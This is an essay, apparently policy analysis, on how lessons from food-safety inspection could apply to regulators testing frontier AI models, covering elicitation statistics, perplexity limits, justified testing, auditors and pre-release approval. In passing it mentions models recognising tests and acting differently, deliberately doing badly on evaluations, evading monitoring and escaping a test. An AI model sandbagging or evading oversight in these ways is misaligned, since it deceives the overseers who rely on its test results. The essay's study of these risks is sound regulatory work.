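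The regulator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since refusals can hide an ability. It can learn more if it is also allowed to train the model further or see the probabilities behind its answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the model's replies needs about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. With access to the probability of each successive word, the tester could calculate the chance of that exact answer almost at once. Seeing the probabilities helps less with long tasks, where many sequences of actions might succeed.

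Developers have reasons to limit this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. They suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers and giving evaluators a controlled interface. But unless the interface also hides the questions from the developer, the regulator can use each secret question only once.

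A regulator needs people who understand weapons or network attacks to write new test questions, and people who understand AI models to get the best answers from those models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in other industries and gave a first, rough estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. That estimate covers more than secret tests, but a regulator with a dozen specialists would probably still have to choose which of a developer's claims to test.

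### What a hundred failures can show

Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. Its true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, set the chance of 100 failures to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If a model fails in all 100 test attempts, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds in less than about 3% of attempts. (When there are no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) That may be low enough if an attacker gets one try. But an attacker who can try 10,000 times would expect about 300 successes at a 3% rate, and far lower rates would still be dangerous.

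| True success rate | Chance that all 100 test attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

Running more tests gives a regulator more assurance, but only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that someone with 10,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a regulator would need about 584,000 attempts without a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the UK institute's hardest network had a median cost of $168, and at that price the attempts would cost about $98 million.

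Whether an attacker can use 10,000 attempts depends on the task. A hacker can have a program check whether each attack worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to check the model's instructions in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive, so a 3% bound is more reassuring for that task.

The attempts may also not be independent. If a model lacks a fact it needs, it may fail 10,000 times for the same reason, and the table then overstates the danger. The same problem can make the regulator's test look stronger than it is, because ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide less evidence about the model's general ability than one attempt at each of 100 different tasks.

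The 3% bound applies only to the tasks that the testers used and to one version of the model, run with one set of instructions, tools and time limits. No formula extends the result to a better set-up, so someone else may get the model to succeed even though all 100 attempts failed. A single success would prove that the model can do the task, provided that it hadn't seen the answer or found an accidental shortcut.

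### How much elicitation changes a score

Test results can fall well short of what a model can do. Refusals alone may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions by as much as 27 percentage points, and its browser attack succeeded only after more than a day of work.

Extra attempts have a similar effect. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can report the 5% figure truthfully, even though the 92% figure is the one that matters to an attacker with a modest budget.

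Further training can also change the result. OpenAI's launch charts for its o3 model indicate that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88% as the company increased the computing power used in one stage of training roughly 10,000-fold. Few attackers could afford that much computing power, but the developer can, so a test of an early version of a model may soon be out of date.

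A regulator could ask for scores at several levels of effort, such as one, ten and 100 hours. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. Evaluators have also found that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

### Does AI have a critical limit?

A worker cooking beef patties can compare a thermometer reading with 155°F, and an inspector can repeat the measurement with a different thermometer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), suggested a measure that might play a similar role for AI models. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. For a text of N tokens:

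log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

A lower value means better predictions. At 0.7, assuming natural logarithms, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 50%.

Perplexity is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on clever prompts or on guessing the threat in advance. Pachocki argues that AI's varied abilities come mostly from one process, learning to predict, or equivalently compress, large amounts of data. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters the range of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 30 November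 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Developers could reach such a limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

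Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls pretraining loss, the same measure, an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out.

First, perplexity doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 on the same measure, against 149 for o3. A limit on how low perplexity could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

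Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

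Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But the point about reinforcement learning is convincing, and OpenAI's own data supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although the company released them almost three years apart. The evidence on gaming is less clear. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular set of text.

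Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one uses 1,300 tokens and the other 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second model wrongly looks much better. Davidmanheim says this would make Anthropic's models appear closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of characters, fixes the problem. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard.

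A regulator could run its own perplexity test with secret text and little computing, but it would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published figures are harder to check because the test text came from its own code. The sample was also small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

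The larger problem is that nobody knows which perplexity value is dangerous. Food scientists can measure how many bacteria survive at a given temperature, so they have evidence for setting a cooking limit. Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. For now, perplexity is better suited to deciding when to test a model than whether it is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests running evaluations both during and after training, and a sharp fall in perplexity could be a good trigger for those during training.

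Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki's plan also allows for other measurements, so the two companies are closer than the dispute suggests. But Kaplan's additions bring back the elicitation problems that perplexity avoids. Neither proposal gives a regulator a single number to use as food safety uses 155°F.

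### Making developers justify their tests

Without a critical limit, a developer has to argue from its test scores to the claim that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require that argument in writing. The developer would list the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. For a model that already exists, there are three main assumptions:

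- The developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task they stand for.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability by asking it to write attacks on known software flaws, and the model fails. That is reassuring only if breaking into a network requires this skill, and the model might instead trick an employee into revealing a password. Repeating the test would not reveal this gap, but a reviewer could point it out without running the model. The developer would then have to test for deception or explain why that route wouldn't work.

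Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers often test for an early warning sign, an ability they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the sign comes first, and early enough for them to respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current method can predict how long the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

They think developers could justify their assumptions about misuse by people much more easily than their assumptions about a model acting on its own. Testers can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, so if the testers fail, the criminals probably will too. But a model acting on its own might find a route to harm that no person has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

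Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, even if the model did nothing alarming in them. They argue that a test with unjustified assumptions provides false comfort, so the developer should bear the burden of proof. But they say that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. Applied strictly, their rule could stop much of frontier AI development at once. Some supporters would welcome that, but most developers would call it a ban for lacking proof that nobody can yet provide.

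Under a milder rule, the regulator could require more tests or stronger safeguards when a justification is weak, and order a halt only for the most serious gaps. That would be closer to HACCP, where a plant has to support its critical limits and an inspector can challenge them. It would also give developers a reason to fund the missing research, such as studies of whether people who do well on a harmless stand-in task also do well on a harder one. Some justifications would have to stay confidential because a full list of threats could give attackers ideas, so the public would again depend on the reviewers' judgement.

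## Which parts of food inspection carry over to AI, and who should run the tests

Under a rule that makes developers justify their tests, developers still design the tests themselves. Governments regulate food, chemical plants and pollution in the same way, and Coglianese and Lazer developed a theory of when this approach makes sense.

### When a company should design its own controls

A government can regulate a company's methods, its results or its planning. A rule on methods might require a particular oven, and a rule on results might cap the share of chickens with *Salmonella*. Regulation of planning, called management-based regulation, is the approach behind HACCP. It requires the company to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan.

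Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure results and how similar the companies are. They also count change over time as variety, because a rule on methods goes out of date when the technology changes.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Regulate methods or results | Regulate results |
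| **Results costly to measure** | Regulate methods | Regulate planning |

Food belongs in the bottom-right cell because laboratory results often arrive after perishable food has shipped, and because plants differ widely. The FDA found that even among juice makers, no two used the same ingredients, technique and facilities.

Frontier AI seems to belong there too. The goal is to avoid a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that result in advance, and test scores are an uncertain substitute. The leading developers are more alike than a sausage maker and a chicken slaughterhouse, but their methods change within months. Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform tests suit general-purpose models, but would accept them for narrow products, such as an AI braking system in a car. They would also accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to refer anyone who asks for self-harm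 instructions to a crisis line.

The theory gives less reason to expect that companies will plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer model a company that first decides whether to look for problems, at a cost C, and then whether to act on what it finds. Acting brings a gain or loss M, which the company learns only by looking. Without regulation, the company looks if the expected value of M exceeds C.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that looking reveals a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will spend up to that amount. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million:

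E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

If a regulator punishes companies only for failing to fix known problems, a company can do better by not looking for them, and fewer problems may be found. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that where companies gain too little from looking for problems or from fixing them, as in food safety, the law has to require both.

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thorough test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that delays a release at a cost of $100 million. The developer expects to lose $12 million by testing. If a regulator would notice a poor test half the time, the fine has to exceed $24 million to make thorough testing worthwhile. If it would notice only one time in 20, the fine has to exceed $240 million. Developers have other reasons to test,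 including their reputation and their own wish to avoid disaster, so the fines needed would be lower in practice, but a regulator that rarely recognises a poor test would still need very large ones.

Even in food safety, poor plans were hard to recognise. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, nearly all because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Inspectors stationed in plants could tell whether workers followed the plan but not whether it was any good. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a company's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, which are the ones it can most easily keep to itself.

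### How frontier AI differs from meat

FSIS oversees thousands of plants, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so close scrutiny is more practical. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the FDA could visit fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. A regulator with five companies to watch could be present for every major test. But each company would be rich, politically important and hard to replace, so suspending one would take more courage than suspending a meat production line.

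Copying also helps the regulator, because every copy of a model is identical when it leaves the developer, so a test of one copy applies to all of them. With food, one package of liverwurst may contain *Listeria* while the next is clean. But a dangerous flaw in a model is also in every copy, and customers can retrain the model or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a regulator must then decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is much easier to decide for a drug molecule.

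The hazards of AI are less well known than those of drugs. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure how often it happens. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to the possible harms or even list them all. They compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that US authorities ran in housing finance before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

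Developers also release new models quickly. A plant that has validated its oven settings can use them for the next batch of patties, but a developer's old test results may be weak evidence about a model trained three months later.

The most important difference between food and AI is that some harms from AI might happen only once. Food regulators learned a good deal from outbreaks, starting with the one at Jack in the Box, and tightened their rules afterwards. That was a terrible way to learn, but no outbreak was large enough to make the lessons useless, as an engineered pandemic might be.

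These differences mean that an AI regulator can look much more closely than a meat inspector, and has to, because it may not get a second chance.

### Plans, records and samples

Company-written plans carry over to AI because official methods would soon be out of date, but a developer shouldn't decide alone which dangers to consider. The government could publish a minimum list of dangers and require developers to add to it. For seafood, the FDA combines a general rule with detailed, nonbinding guidance, and a processor may use other controls if it can show that they are equally safe. An AI regulator could describe a good trial for biological weapons in the same way, and let developers substitute a better one. Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector who has grown too close to a company can interpret vague rules in its favour, and detailed guidance would limit that danger.

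Regulators could also approve AI test plans before developers use them. FSIS doesn't approve HACCP plans in advance. Canada did so for fish processors, but the FDA, which had less money for the job, didn't. Cost is a weak reason to skip approval for AI test plans, because there are so few developers.

Regulators' access to raw company results carries over almost unchanged. Maple Leaf's *Listeria* swab results were in a book that no inspector had to read, and Peanut Corporation of America kept its positive tests to itself. AI testing needs an extra precaution because a developer can run a test in an afternoon and leave no trace. Drug regulation is a better model here than food safety. A company must register an experimental drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so the regulator knows about the trial even if the company dislikes the result. Developers could likewise register each major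 evaluation before running it, which would expose repeated retesting. The regulator would also need staff who are required to read the results.

Independent sampling needs a bigger change. FSIS samples meat because contamination varies between portions. Sampling many copies of the same model would be pointless, so an AI regulator should sample tasks, instructions and tools, and keep some of its questions secret. It should also test a few of the altered versions that customers use, because the developer's tests may not cover them.

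### Limits, repeat failures and pace

An enforceable limit is the hardest feature to transfer to AI. Nobody has an AI equivalent of cooking a patty to 155°F, and even a measurable limit can fail in court, as the *Salmonella* standard did in the *Supreme Beef* case. For now, a law could require testing to include a minimum number of attempts, a minimum amount of computing and complete logs, and forbid a release without them. Meeting these requirements wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but a court could tell whether a company had met them. Scores could then trigger further duties, such as stronger safeguards, without anyone having to claim that models become dangerous at a particular score.

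Escalation for repeated violations carries over easily, and it might have prevented the deaths linked to the Boar's Head plant at Jarratt, where inspectors kept recording violations. As early as 2002, Congress's auditors had found that the Department of Agriculture lacked uniform criteria for identifying repeat violations. Coglianese and Lazer explain that such criteria are hard to write under management-based rules because each violation depends on the plant's own plan and circumstances. An AI law should therefore define a repeat violation in advance. For example, if a dangerous ability reappears after two attempted fixes, a named official might have ten days to restrict the model or explain in writing why not. Coglianese and Crum would also let a company's record determine how closely the regulator watches it. A developer with a poor record might face more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure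 or a requirement to get its plans approved.

Limits on line speed in poultry plants give inspectors time to look. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum period between finishing a model and releasing it, since outside evaluators have sometimes had only a few days. A fixed period is crude but easy to enforce. The rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes. It should also cover heavy use inside the company, since a developer could otherwise rely on a model for weeks before anyone had checked it.

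### Inspectors, auditors and tracing

Whether a regulator needs resident inspectors depends on what it wants to check. Coglianese and Lazer suggest an almost constant presence for routine practices, such as cleaning, that a company might neglect when nobody is watching. Occasional visits are enough to check that a plant has installed a refrigerator. Elicitation is more like cleaning, because testers can be thorough with one model and careless with the next. Ten residents at each of five developers would be only 50 people, though they would need enough expertise to criticise a test as well as watch it. The daily inspections at Maple Leaf's plant showed that being on site isn't enough. Inspectors also become too familiar with a company during long postings, so a regulator should rotate them and limit how soon they can take jobs with the companies they inspected.

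Separating the auditor from the payer carries over too. The peanut and cantaloupe outbreaks both began at businesses that had paid for the audits that gave them excellent scores, and the experiment in Gujarat showed that auditors reported more honestly after researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. AI developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator could assign auditors at random. With only three or four qualified firms, some would have conflicts of interest and all would audit the same few developers repeatedly. Random assignment would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract, but the regulator would also have to repeat part of the auditors' work.

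Tracing carries over worst, because text from an AI model usually has nothing that helps identify its source the way the bacterial genomes compared by PulseNet do. Developers could keep usage logs for a fixed period and report near misses, such as an attempted attack or an agent that escapes a test. That would help with small, repeated harms but do less to deter a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Food regulators can use tracing to catch some of what inspection misses, but an AI regulator would have to rely more on checks before release.

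### Developer testing with outside verification

Coglianese and Crum come closest to recommending the HACCP arrangement for AI. They would have companies document what their systems are for, identify how they could fail, test for those failures and open the records to regulators or outside auditors. They cite evidence that this approach has worked elsewhere, including a fall in toxic pollution in states that required companies to plan for it and fewer illnesses after the FDA adopted HACCP for juice.

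The obvious objection to self-inspection is that a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release shouldn't judge whether it is safe. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes can fly, and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough.

This is right about the decision, but it doesn't settle who should run the tests. Drug companies conduct or pay for most of their own trials, while the regulator sets the conditions and makes the decision. Letting AI developers run their own tests is defensible on similar terms, if someone else can see all the results and stop the release. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that companies left without oversight may produce plans that are mere paperwork.

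### Licensed private verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met its chosen body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball compares this to the way fraud victims can't sue a telephone company just because a swindler used its lines.

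Ball opposes a single government regulator partly because lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens could all lobby it to slow the technology down. Ball also argues that governments adopt new technology late and that Congress underfunds even work it supports, such as enforcing export controls on AI chips. Competing private bodies could try different methods and hire more freely.

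The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* puts the main objection in its title and proposes requiring liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. This gives the insurer a better incentive than a food auditor has, at least for harms it could afford to cover. An insurer with $20 billion would go bankrupt after either a $100 billion disaster or a $10 trillion one, so it has little reason to distinguish between them.

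Ball acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it. Fathom, which promotes a similar model, replies that competing verifiers would all be held to one public standard and judged by real-world outcomes. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, where a careless verifier's clients would soon show a worse record. But catastrophes are too rare to reveal a careless verifier in time, so the government would have to check the verifiers' work directly.

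The voluntary design is also weak because legal protection is worth most to developers that expect to be sued and lose. A developer that thinks the courts will never hold it responsible has little reason to join, however dangerous its models are. Gillian Hadfield's earlier version, which the Institute for Law & AI also describes, avoids this by requiring developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same of the largest companies.

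### A profession of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to financial auditing. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would also choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1, its recommended minimum for frontier AI, matches the best current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and relies less on what the company says. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Each finding would also include the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when they changed. This improves on the yearly score that Jensen Farms could still show its buyers after it had stopped chlorinating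 its water.

Outside audits have growing support in Washington, and Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* treats mandatory audits as the baseline for responsible development. But the AI auditing profession barely exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Auditors who depend on a few very large clients might also become as lenient as the food auditors did.

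Brundage and colleagues address both problems. They propose accreditation, a body that could punish bad auditors, standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also note that companies already trust financial auditors and security testers with sensitive information. But they don't settle how to pay auditors without making them dependent on developers, and call only for urgent work on alternatives. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how auditors are paid is too important to leave until later.

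### Approval before release

Under drug-style approval, a company has to test its product and can't sell it until a regulator accepts the results. The psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress in 2023 to create a similar system for AI. Carpenter and Ezell, who examine the idea without endorsing it, explain that the power to refuse approval is effective because it makes companies run more tests than they otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator wants. A company with other products in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review those products.

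The most serious objection to requiring approval is that regulators would need a reliable test. Researchers can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients in a drug trial, but they can't run a trial to count the engineered pandemics an AI model would cause. Without good measures, officials might approve a dangerous model because its risk scores were low, or block a useful one because nobody could prove it safe. Approval at release could also come too late. A failed drug harms nobody if it stays in the laboratory, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it, so a regulator might need to approve training as well.

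Enforcement would also be difficult. Even in medicine, companies don't always finish the studies they promise. They committed to 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. AI has one advantage, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could probably detect an unreported project.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug approval didn't begin with good tests either. The 1906 food and drug law let the government act only after a product was on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that they worked in 1962. Lighter rules on AI, such as mandatory reporting, could produce the evidence that approval would later need. This is a good argument for starting now, but drug regulators had more than half a century to learn, and Carpenter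 and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might do irreversible damage while regulators are still learning.

That danger is a reason to make approval temporary and to limit what it implies. A regulator could refuse a release because the testing was incomplete or the safeguards had failed, without certifying that the models it approved were safe.

### Direct government testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists. The government could later hand the work to approved private firms as they mature, while keeping the authority to step in. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* supports part of this case by acknowledging that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that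 no private company can replicate.

Ball's doubts about government apply most strongly to an agency that runs the tests itself. Such an agency needs scarce specialists, expensive computing and a budget that lasts through changes of administration, and it could lose staff as quickly as FSIS recently has. Governments also want powerful models for their own militaries and intelligence agencies, which gives them a reason to overlook some dangers.

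But Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able staff. The British institute has since tested the newest models on networks it built itself. Governments can also employ very large numbers of inspectors when they consider an industry important enough. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at US government agencies in 2022. Testing a handful of AI developers would take a small fraction of that, especially if the government ran only the tests that depend on secret knowledge or that developers have the strongest reason to skimp on.
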